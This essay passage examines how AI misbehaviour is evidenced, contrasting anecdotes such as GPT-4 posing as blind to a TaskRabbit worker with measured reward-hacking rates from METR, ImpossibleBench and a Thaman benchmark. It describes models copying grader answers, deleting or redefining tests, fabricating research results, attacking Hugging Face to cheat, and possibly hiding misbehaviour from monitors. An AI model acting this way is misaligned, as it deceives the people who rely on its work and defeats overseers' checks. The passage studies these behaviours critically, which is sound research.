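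Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and exaggerated interpretation. Their main anecdote comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), and pretended to be blind. People who repeat this often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much other help it had. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who report a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

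Only part of this criticism applies to the collections. The complaint about missing frequencies applies in full, but showing specification gaming takes less evidence than showing scheming. A researcher who claims scheming needs evidence about a model's goals and what it conceals, whereas knowing the NERO robots' fitness function and seeing them climb is enough to show that they gamed it. Summerfield and colleagues themselves cite specification gaming, including DeepMind's 2020 article, as a reason to take scheming seriously.

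Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that anecdotes are good enough when the concern is worst cases. They compare a strange result to a tennis player calling a good serve out. One bad call doesn't show whether the player cheats or made a mistake. The comparison is convincing for claims about a model's tendencies but less so for claims about its abilities, because a model that breaks out of its test environment even once is able to do so. Summerfield and colleagues also concede that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, so researchers sometimes have good reason to publish early.

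In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Harry Mayne gives anecdotes a limited role. Existence proofs add a threat to the list, and measurements of how often it occurs then help people decide how much money and effort it deserves. He takes seriously the argument that "scary demos" attract funding and talent, and guesses that this benefit outweighs the misdirected effort. But he also argues that exaggeration damages the field's credibility, that money stays with whichever threat had the best demo, and that poor tests make it hard to tell whether anyone is making progress. The limited role he describes suits the master list well, since designers can use a list of loopholes to see what to test for.

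### Useful stories that are not true

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen decides against using the story of the tanks and the weather even to teach how such a mistake can happen, though a false story might be enough for that. He thinks fiction, especially the *Terminator* films, already has too much influence on discussions of AI risk. The legend also gives listeners no idea how common or serious such mistakes are, and it doesn't help people who build diagnostic tools, because they need real failures to test their tools on.

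His most interesting objection is that the legend may make people complacent. They may conclude that neural networks are toys that fail in amusing ways, and that anyone can diagnose the failures by looking at the photographs. He worries more about adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network, because the network may work perfectly until it receives one.

Some true stories also teach the same lesson. One of Branwen's examples is a 2017 competition to classify fish in photographs. A contestant's program did well at first and then failed on the photographs used to validate submissions, because it had used the boat in a picture as a clue to the kind of fish.

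The best argument for using a parable is that it can leave out everything except the mechanism. The web author Neil Fraser admitted that the tank story might be apocryphal, but said this "doesn't really matter" because it illustrates the problem perfectly. Yudkowsky called it a parable that "might or might not be fact". Thomas Dietterich knew the story might be untrue, but it helped him recognize "the oldest mistake in the book" when his program classified insects by the bubbles around them. He had made the mistake despite knowing the story.

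A label is easily lost, as it was when Dreyfus dropped "the legend of" from his second version. A hypothetical is safer:

If someone photographs tanks only on sunny days and empty woods only on cloudy ones, a network could score perfectly by measuring brightness.

This version teaches the same lesson in two sentences and leaves out the army and the Pentagon, which a later writer could mistake for history. Branwen is right to object to telling the legend as fact, and a documented case is usually better than either version. But a hypothetical is honest, and a teacher with one minute may well prefer it.

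### What measurement adds

Since 2025, researchers have measured how often language models exploit a reward or a test, a behavior usually called reward hacking. For example, *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, automatically monitored the models' written reasoning to detect and catalogue cheating in its evaluations.

According to *EvilGenie* (2025), METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 3.6%. It also gives METR's error rates for automated detection, which missed 16.7% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones. At those rates, a monitor would correctly flag 15 of the 18 cheating runs and wrongly flag about 35 of the others. Counting every flag as cheating would nearly triple the rate, so somebody has to check the flags.

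Another METR experiment from 2025, which Rogero reprints, found reward hacking in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and with an instruction to use methods the task's designer likely intended, it was 95%. The gap between 2.3% and 80% shows how much a rate depends on the conditions of the test. An outsider has since repeated one of METR's results, which nobody can do with William Punch's carbon-atom anecdote. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, written after a one-week course project, reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs by an automated judge's count, and in 3 of 10 after a more situational instruction.

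*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most disputes about what counts as cheating by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass reveals a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on repairs to real software, but only 2.9% of a set based on short programming problems.

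The wording of the prompt mattered even more. On another version of the short problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% with their strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and point out any test that contradicted the instructions. On the software repairs, letting the model hand the problem to a human reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. These results support the view that loopholes can be closed, at least for this model and these tasks.

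*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used tasks that can be solved honestly but also offer shortcuts, because a model facing an impossible task has no honest way to pass. In one task, the model had to search a large log file for certain records. An honest solution took about eight steps, but o3 finished in two by copying the answers from a file meant for the grader. Thaman tested 13 models, logged every command and file access, and applied fixed rules to decide which runs counted as exploits.

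The rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The zeros are estimates, with confidence intervals reaching 1.3%. When Thaman made the honest work harder without changing the available shortcuts, the rate rose for all 13 models, including the two Claude models, which rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Restricting access to files and protecting the grading reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of correct answers. All 13 models are now dated, but the comparison between easy and hard tasks is still useful because it shows why a low rate on an easy test shouldn't be trusted.

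By 2026, models cheated often enough to interfere with measurements of what they can do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

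| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. No collection of anecdotes could have shown how large the effect was.

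A rate also needs a careful description. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends stating what counts as one case, whether the model could see the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, who or what decided that a run was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after someone closed the loophole. The rule for what counts as an exploit can change a result considerably. For example, Summerfield and colleagues point out that a study of models cheating at chess counted some merely unexpected moves as hacks.

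Measured trends are even harder to find. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of runs on one set of tasks in early 2026. GPT-5's rate was 2.3%, but on different tasks, so the two rates don't show a trend. Rogero reviewed several studies and found mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. To show a trend, researchers would have to give successive models the same tasks and prompts and judge them by the same rules. They would also need to include some hard tasks, because newer models may solve the old ones easily without cheating.

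### Where anecdotes still help

Benchmarks mainly detect behaviours their designers thought to look for. Thaman warns that his rules may miss new kinds of exploit, so he treats his rates as lower bounds. Somebody has to notice a behaviour before anyone can count it, and anecdotes are most useful at this stage. One of the complaints that prompted *ImpossibleBench* came from a developer who said an AI assistant had "just casually deleted my test file". Zhong and colleagues then read transcripts and found stranger tricks, such as redefining "equals" so that a wrong answer matched any expected value.

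METR also collected incidents for a review of risks at four AI companies, drawing on public reports, private reports from the companies, and cheating in its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains how it scored each incident for overreach (how far the AI knowingly exceeded what the user intended) and for deceptiveness. METR put little weight on staged demonstrations or on benchmarks of how readily models misbehave. Its incident set is still a collection of anecdotes, but it has written definitions and scores that others can dispute, much like Whiten and Byrne's catalogue of primate deception.

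OpenAI's 2026 incident reports are better records than most of the stories from 2018. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. According to Rogero, OpenAI published a report that month, two speakers presented the incident at a security conference on 6 August, and three investigators published a separate account on METR's blog on 26 August.

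The Hugging Face report also concerns an outside victim, which may have its own records. The public account includes facts that embarrass OpenAI. Its models had exploited an internal system for more than two months before a crash revealed it, and OpenAI continued training them after fixing the flaws. The case gets a B on the tracing scale. An A would require logs or models that outsiders could inspect.

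Some disclosures are less detailed. According to R&D World, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". That sentence is less informative than most rows of the master list, which at least describe the task and the trick.

Selection remains a problem even in the best reports, because a company largely decides which incidents outsiders hear about. METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, although METR says its conclusions did not change. According to METR, OpenAI monitors its internal use of models extensively, so it could publish the number of incidents it found alongside the number of sessions it monitored, a count the contributors of 2018 usually lacked.

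That would give a rate of detected incidents, which could fall even if incidents were no rarer. METR says it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to evade detection.
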